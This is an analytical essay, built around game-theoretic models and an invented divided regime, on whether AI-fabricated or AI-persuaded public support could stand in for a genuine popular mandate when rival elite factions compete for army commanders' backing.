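# Could AI-manufactured consent replace a genuine popular mandate in struggles between rival elites?

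## What does a popular mandate do for one faction of a ruling elite?

A popular mandate is a claim that the public has authorised someone to rule or carry out a policy, usually through a vote or visible mass support. Elected governments invoke mandates against their opponents, and so do factions inside authoritarian regimes, especially when leaders have fallen out and neither side can order the other to give way. A faction in that position may seek support outside the ruling circle. It may also try to produce that support itself. Manufactured consent covers support that people fabricate, organise or win through persuasion for their own benefit. AI has made parts of that work much cheaper, which raises the question of whether a faction could do without an independent public.

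### A divided regime

Political scientists often sort the sides of such a quarrel into hardliners, who want to keep the regime closed, and softliners, who favour opening it. The labels owe much to Guillermo O'Donnell and Philippe Schmitter. *Guillermo O'Donnell's 'Thoughtful Wishing' about Democracy and Regime Change* (Biekart, 2015) quotes their 1986 description at length. On their account, softliners may be just as ready as hardliners to use repression early in a regime's life. Hardliners think authoritarian rule can and should go on, while softliners later come to think that the regime will soon need some form of electoral legitimation and cannot wait too long before allowing some freedoms. A softliner may well want the regime to hold an election and still want to win it.

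In an invented country, the president is dying without an agreed successor. A reform faction under the prime minister (the softliners) wants to hold elections. A security faction under the interior minister (the hardliners) wants to keep things as they are, and its people run most of the state. Neither faction controls the army. Five army commanders have yet to choose a side, and the reformers need three of them. A foreign patron, the government that lends the country money and sells it weapons, is also waiting to see whom to deal with. *What Coups and Elections Have in Common* (Woldense and Sudduth, 2022) describes coups as closely related to elections, since both transfer power. In this example, the five commanders are in effect the voters.

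A Wilson Center working paper, *Some problems in the study of the transition to democracy*, treats a ruling bloc member's decision to move against the regime as a bet on whether enough others will follow. He shares in the victory if they do and suffers if they don't. Staying with the regime is safe if the move against it fails but dangerous if it succeeds.

A change in how a commander expects his colleagues to act can reverse his choice, even if his opinion of the reforms stays the same. Suppose he has four colleagues and cares only about ending up on the winning side. If exactly two of them join the reformers, his own choice decides the outcome and he wins either way. He should therefore join if he thinks three or four are more likely to join than none or one. If he gives each colleague an independent 40% chance of joining, the probability is about 18% that three or four will join and about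 48% that none or one will, so he doesn't join. If he raises his estimate to 60%, the two probabilities swap and he joins.

*Some problems in the study of the transition to democracy* argues that even stable interests can predict behaviour badly, because expectations of success change faster. A leader's approaching death, an economic crisis or mass unrest can change them. According to the paper, a regime first begins to split when some of its members seek support outside the ruling bloc. This is risky for them because it is often followed by mobilisation that brings in far more people than the partners they chose. A faction would find it attractive to gain outside support without that mobilisation.

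### Mandate and legitimacy

Legitimacy is broader than a mandate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) distinguishes descriptive legitimacy, which concerns what people believe about their rulers, from normative legitimacy, which concerns whether the rulers' power meets some standard of acceptability. In a struggle between factions, descriptive legitimacy matters more, although the participants argue in normative terms.

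The descriptive tradition starts with the German sociologist Max Weber, in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*. He thought that habit, personal advantage and loyalty were not enough to sustain a system of rule, so rulers also cultivate a belief in their legitimacy. That belief may rest on legality, tradition, or devotion to an exceptional leader (charisma). Weber recognised that people may feign loyalty out of opportunism, but he thought a claim to legitimacy still supports the rulers so long as people treat it as valid to a significant degree. He also thought that rulers can drop even the pretence of a claim if their guards share their interests and their subjects are helpless. Even then, in his view, the rulers' relationship with their own staff depends on some form of legitimacy, and that form shapes the whole system. In the invented country, the commanders belong to that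 staff, so a mandate that sways them may be enough, whatever the villagers think.

David Beetham (1991), in *The Legitimation of Power*, called Weber's influence on the subject "an almost unqualified disaster". If legitimacy is just the belief in it, he argued, then any ruler with good enough public relations has it, and the communist regimes of Eastern Europe fell in 1989 because their publicity was poor. For Beetham, power is legitimate when people can justify it in terms of beliefs they already hold, whether or not anyone has talked them into calling it legitimate. He set three conditions, each of which can hold to a greater or lesser degree:

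- Rulers acquire and exercise power according to established rules.
- Beliefs that rulers and ruled share can justify those rules.
- The ruled, or the most significant among them, perform acts that express consent, such as voting, swearing allegiance or joining an acclamation.

The acts in the last condition bind the people who perform them and give the ruler something to show to third parties who took no part. Beetham counts only the public actions of the ruled as legitimation, and expressly excludes a ruler's own propaganda.

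Manufactured consent could satisfy the two theories in different ways. Weber's account includes people whom a campaign has deceived, since they do believe. Beetham's is based on what people do in public, so it can include a voter who believes nothing and voted in return for a favour.

### Strength, coordination and permission

Being able to point to a large majority for reform could help the prime minister in three ways. Arguments about faking a mandate go wrong when they treat these as the same.

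One is as evidence of strength: many people would act if the other side refused to yield. The political scientist Adam Przeworski, in *Minimalist Conception of Democracy*, describes voting as "flexing muscles". If everyone were equally strong and equally armed, the distribution of votes would approximate the result of a war, and the losers could save themselves the fighting. In the simple version of his argument, the winner takes a share *x* of whatever there is to divide. The loser gets 1 − *x* now, plus *V*, the value of staying in the game and perhaps winning next time. Let *R* be what the loser expects from a rebellion. It accepts defeat if

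(1 − *x*) + *V* > *R*.

A believable show of popular support lowers *R*. If the interior minister recognizes the show as fake, *R* doesn't change and *V* probably falls, because a faction that has seen its rival cheat will expect it to cheat again. An exposed forgery can therefore make a fight more likely than it would be with no mandate at all.

*Voting as a Credible Threat* offers a reason why votes should predict fighting. One ballot almost never decides an election and one volunteer almost never decides a war, so people who vote anyway are unusually likely to volunteer to fight as well. Elections can therefore correct the mutual overconfidence that might otherwise lead two factions into civil war. The argument depends on people voting of their own accord, because someone who votes in exchange for a food parcel shows only that they consider the parcel worth the effort of voting.

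Przeworski concedes that this reading fails once war becomes professional and technical, because numbers then no longer indicate military strength. This concession matters a great deal in a country where five men command the army. He thinks votes still reveal who would mutiny and against what. The commanders could not predict the winner of a battle from an election result, but they could learn something about the population they would have to control afterwards.

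A mandate can also help others coordinate. In *Elections, Protest, and Alternation of Power*, Little, Tucker and LaGatta (2013) model an election as only a public signal, information that everyone sees and knows the others see. The announced result is the sum of the incumbent's real popularity, any fraud, and random noise. No rule forces a losing incumbent out, so she chooses whether to leave or stay. If she stays, citizens choose whether to protest, which is safer in a larger crowd.

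Incumbents who lose an election may still leave office. After some results, either a large protest or a small one could be stable, because each citizen does best by doing what the others do. A legal threshold such as 50% of the vote lets citizens coordinate on a large protest if the incumbent falls below it and a small one if she doesn't. An incumbent who falls below it leaves peacefully because she expects a large protest. Little and colleagues note that their "citizens" could be read as elites with the power to oust the regime, which makes the model a fair description of the five commanders.

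A forger could benefit from this, because a commander who privately doubts the prime minister's majority may still act on it if the number is prominent enough that he expects his colleagues to. But coordination still depends partly on accuracy. In the model, this kind of rule-following tends to be possible only when elections are very informative and citizens are not too polarised. Otherwise, citizens' own views of the regime dominate and the threshold has less influence.

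A popular mandate also gives permission, a moral or legal reason to obey. Philosophers use "authority" to mean a right to rule, which on most views brings a duty to obey. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version by the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, in which a legitimate command replaces some of a person's other reasons instead of being weighed alongside them. A commander who accepted the prime minister's authority in this sense could stop guessing about his colleagues and obey because the order came from the rightful government.

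Scholars disagree about how much permission affects obedience. Przeworski knows of no evidence that voting makes people comply with the outcome. Beetham thinks that explaining obedience only by self-interest means using the prison as a model of society, and he points out that rulers without legitimacy have only force to defend them and can fall very quickly once people doubt that force. Both could be right about different officers. Even a cynical commander has some use for permission, since he may have to explain himself to a court or to his own troops.

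### Fabricated, organised and persuaded support

The prime minister could manufacture a majority in several ways. Fabricated support has no real supporters behind it, as when his staff publish a petition with two million signatures, most of them fake. Organised support comes from real people who were paid, pressed or directed to appear, such as civil servants who fill the capital's main square because their managers are taking attendance. Persuaded support comes from real people who sincerely hold the view because a campaign changed their minds. If chatbots spent a year talking with undecided citizens and a third of them came to favour reform, the reformers would have persuaded support.

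The petition is worthless as evidence of strength to anyone who knows how the staff made it, because nobody will turn up to support it. The civil servants are at least real people, and the faction has shown that it can mobilize them, which is a kind of power. But they might not stay in the square once the shooting started. The converts might, though sincere people aren't always brave, and facing soldiers for an afternoon is much harder than having pleasant conversations for a year.

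The ranking is less clear for coordination. Any of the three could lift a commander's guess about his colleagues from 40% to 60%, and a fabricated total announced on every channel might do it better than a slow change of opinion that nobody can see. But exposure of the forgery would also be public, so every commander would learn of it and know that the others had too.

How much permission a faction gains from popular support depends on how people express that support. Beetham distinguishes consent by contract, which includes voting, from consent by mobilisation, such as a rally. A vote acts as a promise, which binds whatever the motive for making it, so a vote cast out of self-interest still confers legitimacy. A rally carries no promise, and its moral force depends on the participants' commitment, so people who attend to advance their careers weaken it. A faction therefore gains less permission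 from a paid crowd than from voters who expect a reward, provided the reward is legal and nobody has coerced them. Invented ballots break the rules of the contest and confer no permission. Support won by persuasion is harder to judge, because the supporters act for themselves and only the origin of their opinions is in doubt.

### What AI changes

Factions forged petitions and filled squares long before computers. AI lowers the cost of some of these methods far more than others. In *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024), Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues judged that the greatest potential impact of language models, the systems behind chatbots, lay in producing persuasive text quickly and cheaply at a roughly human level. They thought newer models might well change that assessment.

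Personas, the invented people who deliver the text, have since drawn as much attention as the text itself. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) describe the AI swarm, a set of coordinated AI-run personas that keep lasting identities and adapt to the people they talk with. They write that a single operator could run thousands of personas, each with a memory of its past and a varied tone, and that the swarm could fit its appeals to each community's slang and beliefs while testing which versions worked. Investigators caught older networks of automated accounts by their repetition. Schroeder and colleagues foresee a new danger, a "synthetic consensus" in which people who normally disagree appear to have come to the same view independently. They present this as a projection that depends on how platforms respond.

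This applies mainly to fabricated and persuaded support, because a swarm cannot stand in a square, although it could help recruit people who will. The types of support also mix in practice. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) predicts that the most plausible near-term threat will be a hybrid, in which AI supplies scale and adaptation while human operators supply cultural knowledge and credibility. Low cost makes signs of support easier for the prime minister to produce, but a sign that anyone can produce for almost nothing proves less than a costly signal, an act too expensive or dangerous for someone without the support.

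### Whether the appearance is enough

Some of this material suggests that elites need only the appearance of support. The commanders and the patron will never meet the public. They see totals, footage and polls, and they act on guesses about one another. If three commanders act because of a forged petition, the reform faction has the army, and by then it hardly matters whether real people signed it. Weber's remark about feigned loyalty fits this view, since a claim is effective when enough of the right people treat it as valid.

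The rival answer is that the appearance of a mandate works only while real people support it. The interior minister has good reason to test the claim, which he can do by arresting the prime minister and waiting to see who comes out in support. If nobody does, all five commanders find out on the same day. A careful commander will think of that before he moves, so the forgery may fail even if nobody exposes it. On this view, people accept a mandate without testing it because its supporters could be called out if necessary.

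The disagreement is partly about time, since a forgery that wins over three commanders in a week may never face the test, and partly about which type of support the faction has manufactured. *Polarization by Design* (2025) models elites who still need a majority but can reshape what the majority wants. It concludes that as AI lowers the cost of persuasion, public preferences become more like something elites can choose and less like a fixed limit on them. If the interior minister arrested a prime minister with that kind of support, real supporters might come out into the streets, even though the prime minister had paid to shape their opinions.

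## How do rivals judge whether claimed support is real?

The five commanders can't interview the whole country. They see what the prime minister's people choose to show them, and they know those people want something from them, so a bare claim of public backing is weak evidence. They learn more by considering how hard a display of support would have been to stage if the public didn't care about reform.

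### Costly signals

An act is a costly signal of support only if it is harder for a faction without support to carry out. A ten-million-dollar advertising campaign costs a popular faction and an unpopular one the same, so it shows only that someone had the money. A march through streets where the police are making arrests is better evidence, because a faction with angry followers can manage it, while a faction without them would have to find thousands of people willing to risk prison for a day's pay.

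*A Model of Protests, Revolution, and Information* (Barbera and Jackson, 2016) uses this idea to explain why people still demonstrate when they could answer a poll. In the model, a revolt succeeds if a large enough share of the population joins. Someone who joins gains θ if the revolt succeeds and loses *C* if it fails. Someone who stays at home normally gets nothing either way. Joining is therefore worthwhile if the person puts the chance of success at *C*/(θ + *C*) or higher.

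Barbera and Jackson then add people who want the revolt to succeed but won't take part, however likely they think it is to succeed. These people will still tell a pollster that they favour change, so a poll counts supporters who would never join a demonstration. Barbera and Jackson think social media posts have the same weakness, except where a regime punishes people merely for saying that they want change. Saying so is then risky, so it gives others some information. AI weakens that exception, because the police can't arrest an invented persona. A thousand critical posts in a police state used to be good evidence of courage, but they are much weaker evidence if software could have written them.

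In a two-step version of the model, moderate opponents of the regime are too pessimistic to revolt, but the angriest opponents are willing to demonstrate first. Suppose either two-thirds or one-third of the population wants change, and half of those people are angry enough to go first. Then a third of the population demonstrates in the first case and a sixth in the second. Both moderates and army commanders can use the size of the crowd to judge how many people want change, and the moderates join the revolt only if they see the larger crowd.

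Crowds are still an imperfect measure of support. *Information Aggregation in Large Protests* (Ekmekci and Lauermann, 2024) finds that the burden of taking part can make a protest more informative, because it makes those who come more credible, but that activists add noise. If 5,000 activists would march about almost anything, a commander can learn very little about everyone else from a crowd of 6,000.

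### What cheap faking does to real support

Suppose the commanders start out thinking there is a 40% chance that the reformers have mass support. A faction that has it produces a visible wave of support (marches, petitions, a flood of posts) 90% of the time. A faction that lacks it can produce a similar-looking wave 10% of the time. The commanders see a wave. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

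P(support | wave) = (0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 0.36 / 0.42 ≈ 86%.

Out of 100 countries like this one, the reformers would have mass support in 40, and a wave would appear in 36 of those. A wave would also appear in 6 of the 60 countries where they lack mass support. So the reformers would have mass support in 36 of the 42 countries with a wave.

Now suppose AI raises the 10% to 80%. There are still 36 real waves but now 48 fake ones, so the commanders' estimate after seeing a wave is 36/84, or 43%. They started at 40%, so the wave barely changes their estimate.

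Whether they act depends on the stakes. Suppose a commander gets 1 if he joins the reformers and they win, −2 if he joins and they lose, and 0 if he stays out. If *p* is the chance that they win, joining is better than staying out when *p* − 2(1 − *p*) > 0, which means *p* > 2/3. (This is Barbera and Jackson's formula with θ = 1 and *C* = 2.) Assume for now that the reformers win if they have mass support and lose if they don't. The table shows how the commanders respond as faking gets easier.

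| Chance that a faction without support can produce a wave | Estimate of support after a wave | Estimate after no wave | Do commanders join after a wave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 86% | 7% | Yes |
| 20% | 75% | 8% | Yes |
| 30% | 67% | 9% | Indifferent |
| 50% | 55% | 12% | No |
| 80% | 43% | 25% | No |

Easy faking does the most damage to reformers whose support is real. They win over the commanders 90% of the time when faking is hard but never when it is easy, even though they have just as many supporters. The forgers' success rate also falls, from 10% to zero. Forgers do best just below the 30% mark, where a faction with no support gets its way almost three times in ten and honest factions do as well as ever. Above that mark, a wave of support doesn't help any faction.

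All this assumes that the commanders know how easy faking has become. If a faction with no support can fake a wave 80% of the time, but the commanders still believe the figure is 10%, they will join after every wave and the faction will succeed four times out of five. A new tool is therefore most dangerous before its targets hear about it. The interior minister benefits if the commanders instead overestimate how easy faking is. If he can convince them that anyone could have made the wave, they won't act on a genuine majority's support, even in a country where nobody has the tools to fake it. This is one form of the liar's dividend, the advantage a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake once fakes are common.

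The two-thirds threshold is only an illustration, and real plotters may be bolder. Capozza argues in *When Coups Win* that plotters move as soon as their prospects justify the risk, so the observed success rate of coups reflects how much plotters stand to lose relative to what they stand to gain. That rate is close to one-half, which would mean that the potential losses and gains are about equal and the threshold is nearer 50%. Commanders with that threshold would tolerate a faking rate of up to 60% but would still stay out at 80%.

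Reformers with real support could try to restore confidence in it by doing something harder to fake. Suppose they call a march under threat of gunfire, which a faction with mass support could carry out half the time and a faction without it only 5% of the time. If faking the online wave doesn't make the march easier to fake, a successful march raises the commanders' confidence that the support is real from 43% to 88%. But supporters then have to risk being shot to produce the confidence that a safer display used to produce.

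The 80% figure is also far too high for some parts of the wave. An AI swarm can write thousands of comments, but it can't put people on a street, so a sensible commander would ignore the posts and keep counting the marchers. The example applies best where most of the evidence of support is online, or where the commander sees the street only through video supplied by others.

### Signals that everyone sees

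The reformers' chances depend partly on how many commanders join them, so each commander is also trying to guess whether the others will join. The discussion so far has left this out by treating each commander's decision separately.

*Popular Protest and Elite Coordination in a Coup d'état* (Casper and Tyson 2014) models this situation. Citizens who want reform must decide whether to protest, and members of the elite must decide whether to attempt a coup. Both groups face the same leadership, and people in both worry about acting alone. Protest pools what citizens know and gives the elite a public signal. *Dual-Layered Coordination and Political Instability* (Tyson and Smith) describes the link between the two groups in that model as purely informational. Protesters help the plotters by giving them information and don't need to use force.

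Casper and Tyson find that elites "overreact" to protest because it is public. Suppose a private informant tells a commander that the provinces have turned against the president. The commander now thinks the president is less likely to survive, but as far as he knows, his colleagues have heard nothing. If he instead sees a crowd fill the capital's main square on the evening news, he may learn no more about the president than the informant could have told him, but he also learns that his colleagues have probably seen the same pictures. That gives him a further reason to act against the president. It makes sense for him to give the crowd more weight than it deserves as evidence about the president, because his colleagues are doing the same.

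They also tested the model on data about protests and coups, and found that protests had a stronger effect on coups in countries with free media. That fits the theory, because free media spread the news. But officers may also trust coverage more when the government doesn't control it. If publicity explains the effect, a faction with a fake crowd needs airtime, but if credibility does, the faction needs coverage from independent journalists, who are likely to find out that the crowd is fake.

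Public information influences even people with good private information. Tyson and Smith model a regime's opponents and supporters as two groups, each trying to coordinate. Everyone gets one public signal and one private one. In the model, public information moves both groups equally, even if one has much better private information. The better-informed group learns less from the public signal but responds more strongly to what it learns, because its members need to match the behaviour of people who have little other information. A commander who has seen the police file proving that the prime minister's staff bused in the crowd may therefore still have to act much like one who hasn't.

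Election results are public signals too. In the basic version of the model by Little and colleagues, everyone knows how much fraud the announced result contains, so the fraud deceives no one. If observers know that the count includes ten stolen percentage points, they read 60% as 50%. But if they only assume the fraud, they would also discount ten points that an incumbent who counted honestly had really won. Easy faking similarly makes real support less useful to the reformers who have it.

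In an extension of the model, nobody knows how much fraud there was, but everyone sees public signs of it, such as press coverage or a report by foreign monitors. Signs of heavy fraud make citizens more willing to protest. A forged vote total can therefore give the forger's opponents a date and a grievance to organise around, provided a credible source exposes it.

Observers can subtract fraud only if they know roughly how much there was. *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change* (Edmond 2011) examines a harder case, in which the amount of manipulation depends on the regime's strength, the very thing observers are trying to judge. A regime knows how strong it is and can pay for propaganda that, taken at face value, makes it look harder to overthrow. Citizens know it has a reason to do this. But the regimes most willing to pay are those whose survival is in doubt, so a message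 of strength could come from a strong regime or from a shaky one that has spent heavily, and citizens don't know how much to discount it.

In Edmond's model, a regime is less likely to survive an information revolution that raises the quantity and the reliability of information by about the same percentage. AI-made support looks like a different case, since it adds a great deal of material but probably makes the average item less reliable.

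### A signal that nobody believes

A wave of claimed support may still sway a commander even when everyone knows it could easily be fake. He doesn't need to believe in it himself, only to think that his colleagues will act on it, and they may be thinking the same about him. This is a serious objection to the Bayesian example, in which that knowledge stops the wave from working.

In the extreme case, the public makes no difference, and the reformers win if at least three of the five commanders join them. A commander who joins therefore needs at least two of his four colleagues to join as well. With the same stakes as before, he wants a two-thirds chance of that, which he gets if he thinks each colleague, deciding independently, is at least 49% likely to join. This calculation doesn't include the number of real reformers in the country. If all five commanders treat the announcement of a two-million-signature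 petition as the moment to join, the reformers win, even if every commander knows that the prime minister's staff wrote the signatures and knows that the others know it too.

Singh interviewed officers involved in several failed and successful coups in Ghana. According to a War on the Rocks review of the research, most said their political beliefs had little to do with which side they took. They felt that self-interest and responsibility for their soldiers obliged them to side with the likely winner. Capozza goes further, arguing that arms, command and closeness to the centre of power matter in a coup, and that crowd numbers add nothing. If so, popular support is useful to plotters only as a sign of who is likely to win, and faked support could work as well as real support.

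How far the objection reaches depends on what the public can do after the commanders have moved. Suppose that once the commanders have joined, the reformers are certain to win if the public is behind them and win with probability *s* if it isn't. Take the case in which faking is easy, so that the commanders have seen a wave and put the chance of real support at 43%. Even a commander who is sure that all his colleagues will join needs

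0.43 + 0.57*s* > 2/3,

which works out at *s* > 42%. If the army could hold the country without public support more than about 42% of the time, a wave that nobody believes can still set off a successful coup. If it would usually fail, because of strikes, say, or because conscripts won't fire on their neighbours, then the commanders stay out however well they coordinate.

Without the wave, if the commanders had stayed at their original 40%, the figure would have been 44%. So the wave provides very little information here. Almost all its value is as a signal for the five commanders to act at the same time, and a national holiday could serve that purpose too. Why would they choose a display of public support as the signal?

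An election result has an advantage as a cue because its legal threshold gives people an obvious point to coordinate on. The threshold can serve this purpose only when events could go either way. In *A Global Game of Diplomacy*, Malis and Smith (2019) describe a standard result for models of this kind, in which rebelling and abstaining can both be stable outcomes when public information is precise enough. This is why, as Little and colleagues found, the threshold works only if the election is informative. By that logic, an inflated number may still be a good cue if it tracks opinion, but not if everyone knows it is worthless. The petition example avoided this problem by assuming that the commanders had doubts only about one another.

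Real people may not reason as these models require. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026), which estimates a model of this kind for coups, notes that laboratory tests have given only limited support to such models' predictions. In one set of experiments, a simpler account, in which people think only a few steps ahead about what others will do, often fitted their choices better. Such limited reasoning probably helps a forger. A commander who thinks a fake petition has fooled two of his colleagues has a reason to join, and a colleague who sees through the fake may join because he expects that commander to. The petition can therefore work even if it fools no one, as long as the commanders think it has fooled somebody.

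### When both factions can fake

The interior minister can buy the same tools. If the reformers publish two million signatures on Monday, he can publish three million for order and stability on Tuesday. The commanders then no longer have a single cue to follow. If each commander now thinks a colleague is equally likely to join the reformers, side with the minister or wait, the chance that at least two of his four colleagues join the reformers is 41%. That is well short of two-thirds, so he stays out.

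This reply works, but the minister still has the advantage. The reformers need several people to act together, while the minister, whose people already run most of the state, mainly needs them not to. Barbera and Jackson make a similar point about propaganda. If two-thirds of a population would join a revolt and it takes half to succeed, a government can stop it by talking slightly more than a sixth of the population out of joining, because the rest know they are too few. If exactly three commanders lean towards reform, the minister has to unsettle only one of them. He can do that with a petition that nobody believes, provided it makes the commanders less sure of each other.

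A rival might not bother to send a competing signal, though. *Public Communication in Regime Change games* (Lukyanov and Makhmudova, 2025) models a regime and an opposition leader who both know the regime's true strength and can spend resources to distort what citizens see. Each citizen's impression is the regime's real strength, plus its propaganda, minus the opposition's, plus some noise, so equal efforts cancel out. Neither side spends anything when the outcome is already settled. When the regime is on the brink of collapse, it stops producing propaganda because it no longer benefits from it, while the opposition continues. The competing signal may therefore be missing when it would matter most.

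That result assumes that citizens take what they see at face value, which Lukyanov and Makhmudova acknowledge may overstate the power of propaganda. The assumption doesn't fit a general with his own intelligence staff well, but it may fit his conscripts, and he has to consider how they will respond to his orders.

Competing signals can also make public opinion clearer if they take effort to produce. In one of Barbera and Jackson's examples, a third of the population demonstrates for change, and a government that wants to do what is best for the public can't tell whether the rest strongly oppose change or are split between mild supporters and mild opponents. It waits for a counter-demonstration. If the other two-thirds turn out, it keeps the existing policy, and if nobody does, it makes the change. The government would have learned nothing from rival petitions written by software, since either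 side could have produced one whatever the public thought.

The reply is strongest against petitions and waves of online support, which either faction can produce by the next morning, and in a country where the army would struggle to rule without the public. It is weaker against an official vote count, because the law usually names one body to announce the result. A faction that dislikes the total can dispute it but can't easily issue another with the same standing. If the commanders also think they could hold the country without public support, a doubtful count might be enough to unite them. The prime minister would still need the election commission to announce it, and the interior minister's people may well run the commission.

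## Can a managed election produce a result that rivals respect?

In a managed election, people vote while those in power control who may run, what voters hear or how officials count the ballots. Suppose the interior minister doesn't block the prime minister from holding such an election, and the commission announces that the prime minister won by 70% to 30%. The five commanders know that his allies kept two popular candidates off the ballot, and they suspect that somebody padded the count, but they still have to decide how seriously to take the 70%.

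### Why rulers hold elections they control

More than 80% of authoritarian regimes hold legislative or executive elections, according to *Synthesizing Theories of Authoritarian Elections* (Leventoğlu, Malesky and Wen, 2024). The paper lists five reasons scholars have suggested: a ruler may want to show strength, find out who supports him, share power with other members of the elite, buy off opponents, or leave office without a revolution. *The Dictator's Dilemma at the Ballot Box* (Higashijima, 2022) concentrates on three benefits. A landslide discourages challengers, the ruler can learn from local results where he is popular and which of his officials are competent, and the chance of winning a few seats can split the opposition between those who take part and those who refuse.

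These benefits depend on a vote that is at least partly real. If the ruler bars his rivals and stuffs the ballot boxes, he will almost certainly win by a large margin, but nobody, including him, learns much about his popularity from the total. The parties he has shut out also have less to lose by uniting in protest against him. If he runs a cleaner election, he keeps the benefits, but everyone may see him win narrowly or lose. Higashijima calls this trade-off the electoral dilemma.

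Some rulers can reduce their need for fraud by winning real votes, which they do by raising public salaries or building roads and clinics before polling day. Suharto's regime in Indonesia moved from fraud towards patronage in the 1980s. Nursultan Nazarbaev made a similar change in Kazakhstan, helped by natural resource wealth and a dominant party. A fairly clean election in a dictatorship may therefore mean that the ruler was confident of winning.

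According to *Autocratic Elections* (Knutsen, Nygård and Wig, 2017), prominent studies reach opposite conclusions about whether managed elections keep rulers in office.

### The margin and the fraud

Higashijima expects members of the ruling elite to judge whether a ruler will last by his margin of victory. If it is small, they may attempt a coup. In this account, opposition leaders care more about fraud, because heavy fraud shuts them out of power. In Guatemala in 1982, the outgoing president's chosen successor won with only about 39% of the vote, and other officers took the weak result as an opening for a coup.

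Higashijima tested the theory on about 315 elections in 78 countries. He estimated how much fraud each ruler was likely to use, from factors such as the country's oil and gas income, the ruler's organisation and the amount of unrest, then compared that estimate with the recorded level of fraud. Rulers who had rigged far less than estimated had about a 35% chance of losing office through a coup or an election defeat, compared with about 5% for those who had rigged far more. The risk of protest was about 3% for the first group and about 43% for the second.

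This is weaker evidence about coups than it looks. The 35% includes rulers who lost the election, which is more likely when a ruler cheats less. The estimates also explain only about 47% of the variation in fraud, so some rulers who seem to have cheated too much may have been reacting to trouble that the estimates left out. The same trouble could have caused the protests.

In the book's simpler comparison, changes of leader were more closely related to the winning margin than to the amount of fraud, and the reverse was true of protests. The average margin was about 45 percentage points, and coups and upsets tended to follow smaller ones. The prime minister's 40-point win is slightly below that average.

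So the commanders may care more about a big total than an honest one, which would help a forger. But officers can use a total as a cue even if they think it is false, so what else could they learn from it?

### What plotters learn from votes

An officer planning a coup wants to know whether he can remove the president without provoking popular unrest. *From Ballot-Boxes to Barracks* (Rozenas and Zeigler 2019) argues that election results help him judge this, but much less under some electoral rules than others.

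Suppose a president wins 52% of the vote under plurality rules, where the candidate with the most votes wins. All of those voters may want him, or only 30% of voters may want him while another 22% prefer a small party but voted for him to keep out somebody worse. The officer sees 52% in both cases. Under proportional representation, which gives parties seats in line with their votes, the 22% have less reason to abandon their own party. If they voted for it, the president's party would get 30% in the second case and still get 52% in the first, so the officer could tell the two cases apart.

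Rozenas and Zeigler found that incumbents who win larger vote shares face a lower risk of a coup attempt, except in plurality systems, which encourage the strategic voting in this example. They also use the argument to interpret the Spanish military's failed coup of 1936 and the Chilean military's successful one of 1973.

The study compared electoral rules that encourage strategic or sincere voting. It did not compare clean elections with fraudulent ones, so applying its result to managed elections is an inference, but a reasonable one, because padding a count breaks the link between vote share and support at least as badly as strategic voting does. If officers treat a padded total as they seem to treat a plurality result, the 70% won't protect the prime minister, and a low total wouldn't do him much harm either.

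But fraud and strategic voting also differ in ways that matter to an officer. A strategic voter prefers the winner to the main alternative and might defend him against it, whereas a padded vote represents no real person. That makes fraud worse for the prime minister. But to pad a count he needs some control over officials, which an officer may respect.

Officers also watch what happens after the announcement. Wig and Rød (2016), in *Cues to Coup Plotters*, note that a large proportion of coup attempts in autocracies come in the aftermath of elections. They argue that vote shares and the opposition's reaction give elites information about how likely a revolution is. Elites would lose their privileges in a revolution, so they may remove the ruler first, either as a concession to the opposition or to make harsher repression possible. Their comparison of many elections supports the argument that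 coups follow elections in which incumbents reveal weakness. Someone who forges the vote share can't control the reaction to it, so a commander who ignores the 70% may still be alarmed by the crowd that gathers to dispute it.

A ruler can also try to stop the result from being published. In November 2025, days after Guinea-Bissau voted and before any result appeared, President Umaro Sissoco Embaló said that soldiers had deposed him. Amakoh (2026) reports in *Five lessons from Africa's 2025 elections* that Goodluck Jonathan, a former Nigerian president who was observing the election, suggested Embaló had fabricated the crisis to avoid announcing an opposition victory.

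### Rigging as a show of control

Some governments cheat blatantly in elections they would have won anyway. Simpser (2013), in *Why Governments and Parties Manipulate Elections*, argues that they do it to look strong. Citizens, bureaucrats, politicians, unions and businesspeople see what the government can get away with and adjust their behaviour. Gehlbach and Simpser (2015), in *Electoral Manipulation as Bureaucratic Control*, model the effect on bureaucrats. In the model, a bureaucrat works for a ruler only if he thinks the ruler's hold on power is secure, and manipulation can persuade him that it is.

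On this view, the commanders might respect the 70% because they know the prime minister rigged it. Polling officials, police and village heads all did as he asked, and nobody stopped him. The commanders would have learned a good deal about his power, though very little about how popular he is.

Leventoğlu and colleagues object that if a ruler could prove his strength just by cheating and declaring victory, a weak ruler could do the same, and the vote total would not show whether a ruler was strong or weak. Simpser's argument therefore works only if some kinds of rigging are harder for a weak ruler to carry out than for a strong one.

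Harvey and Mukherjee (2018), in *Methods of Election Manipulation and the Likelihood of Post-Election Protest*, found evidence that the method of manipulation affects whether the opposition protests. They studied elections in 108 countries from 1980 to 2004 and distinguished administrative fraud, in which officials stuff boxes or change totals, from intimidating voters and from bribing or otherwise illegally mobilising them. Administrative fraud takes fewer resources because it relies on relatively few people, who are mostly on the state payroll already. Bribery and intimidation need networks of brokers to reach voters and other people to monitor the brokers. Opposition groups were more likely to protest after administrative fraud, but not after bribery or intimidation, which fits the idea that using a method that takes more resources makes the government look harder to beat.

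AI could weaken this signal if it let a ruler rig an election with fewer people. Suppose padding the count takes three officials at each of 2,000 polling stations, or 6,000 people. Under a firm ruler, one official in 10,000 would refuse and go public, compared with one in 1,000 under a shaky ruler. If officials decide independently, the firm ruler has about a 55% chance (0.9999^6,000) of rigging the count without a public refusal, and the shaky ruler has about a 0.2% chance (0.999^6,000). A commander who started out undecided between the two would be almost certain that the ruler was firm after a fraud of that size with no public refusal.

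| People who must cooperate | Firm ruler succeeds | Shaky ruler succeeds | Commander's estimate that the ruler is firm (from 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 55% | 0.2% | over 99% |
| 600 | 94% | 55% | 63% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 99.0% | 50% |

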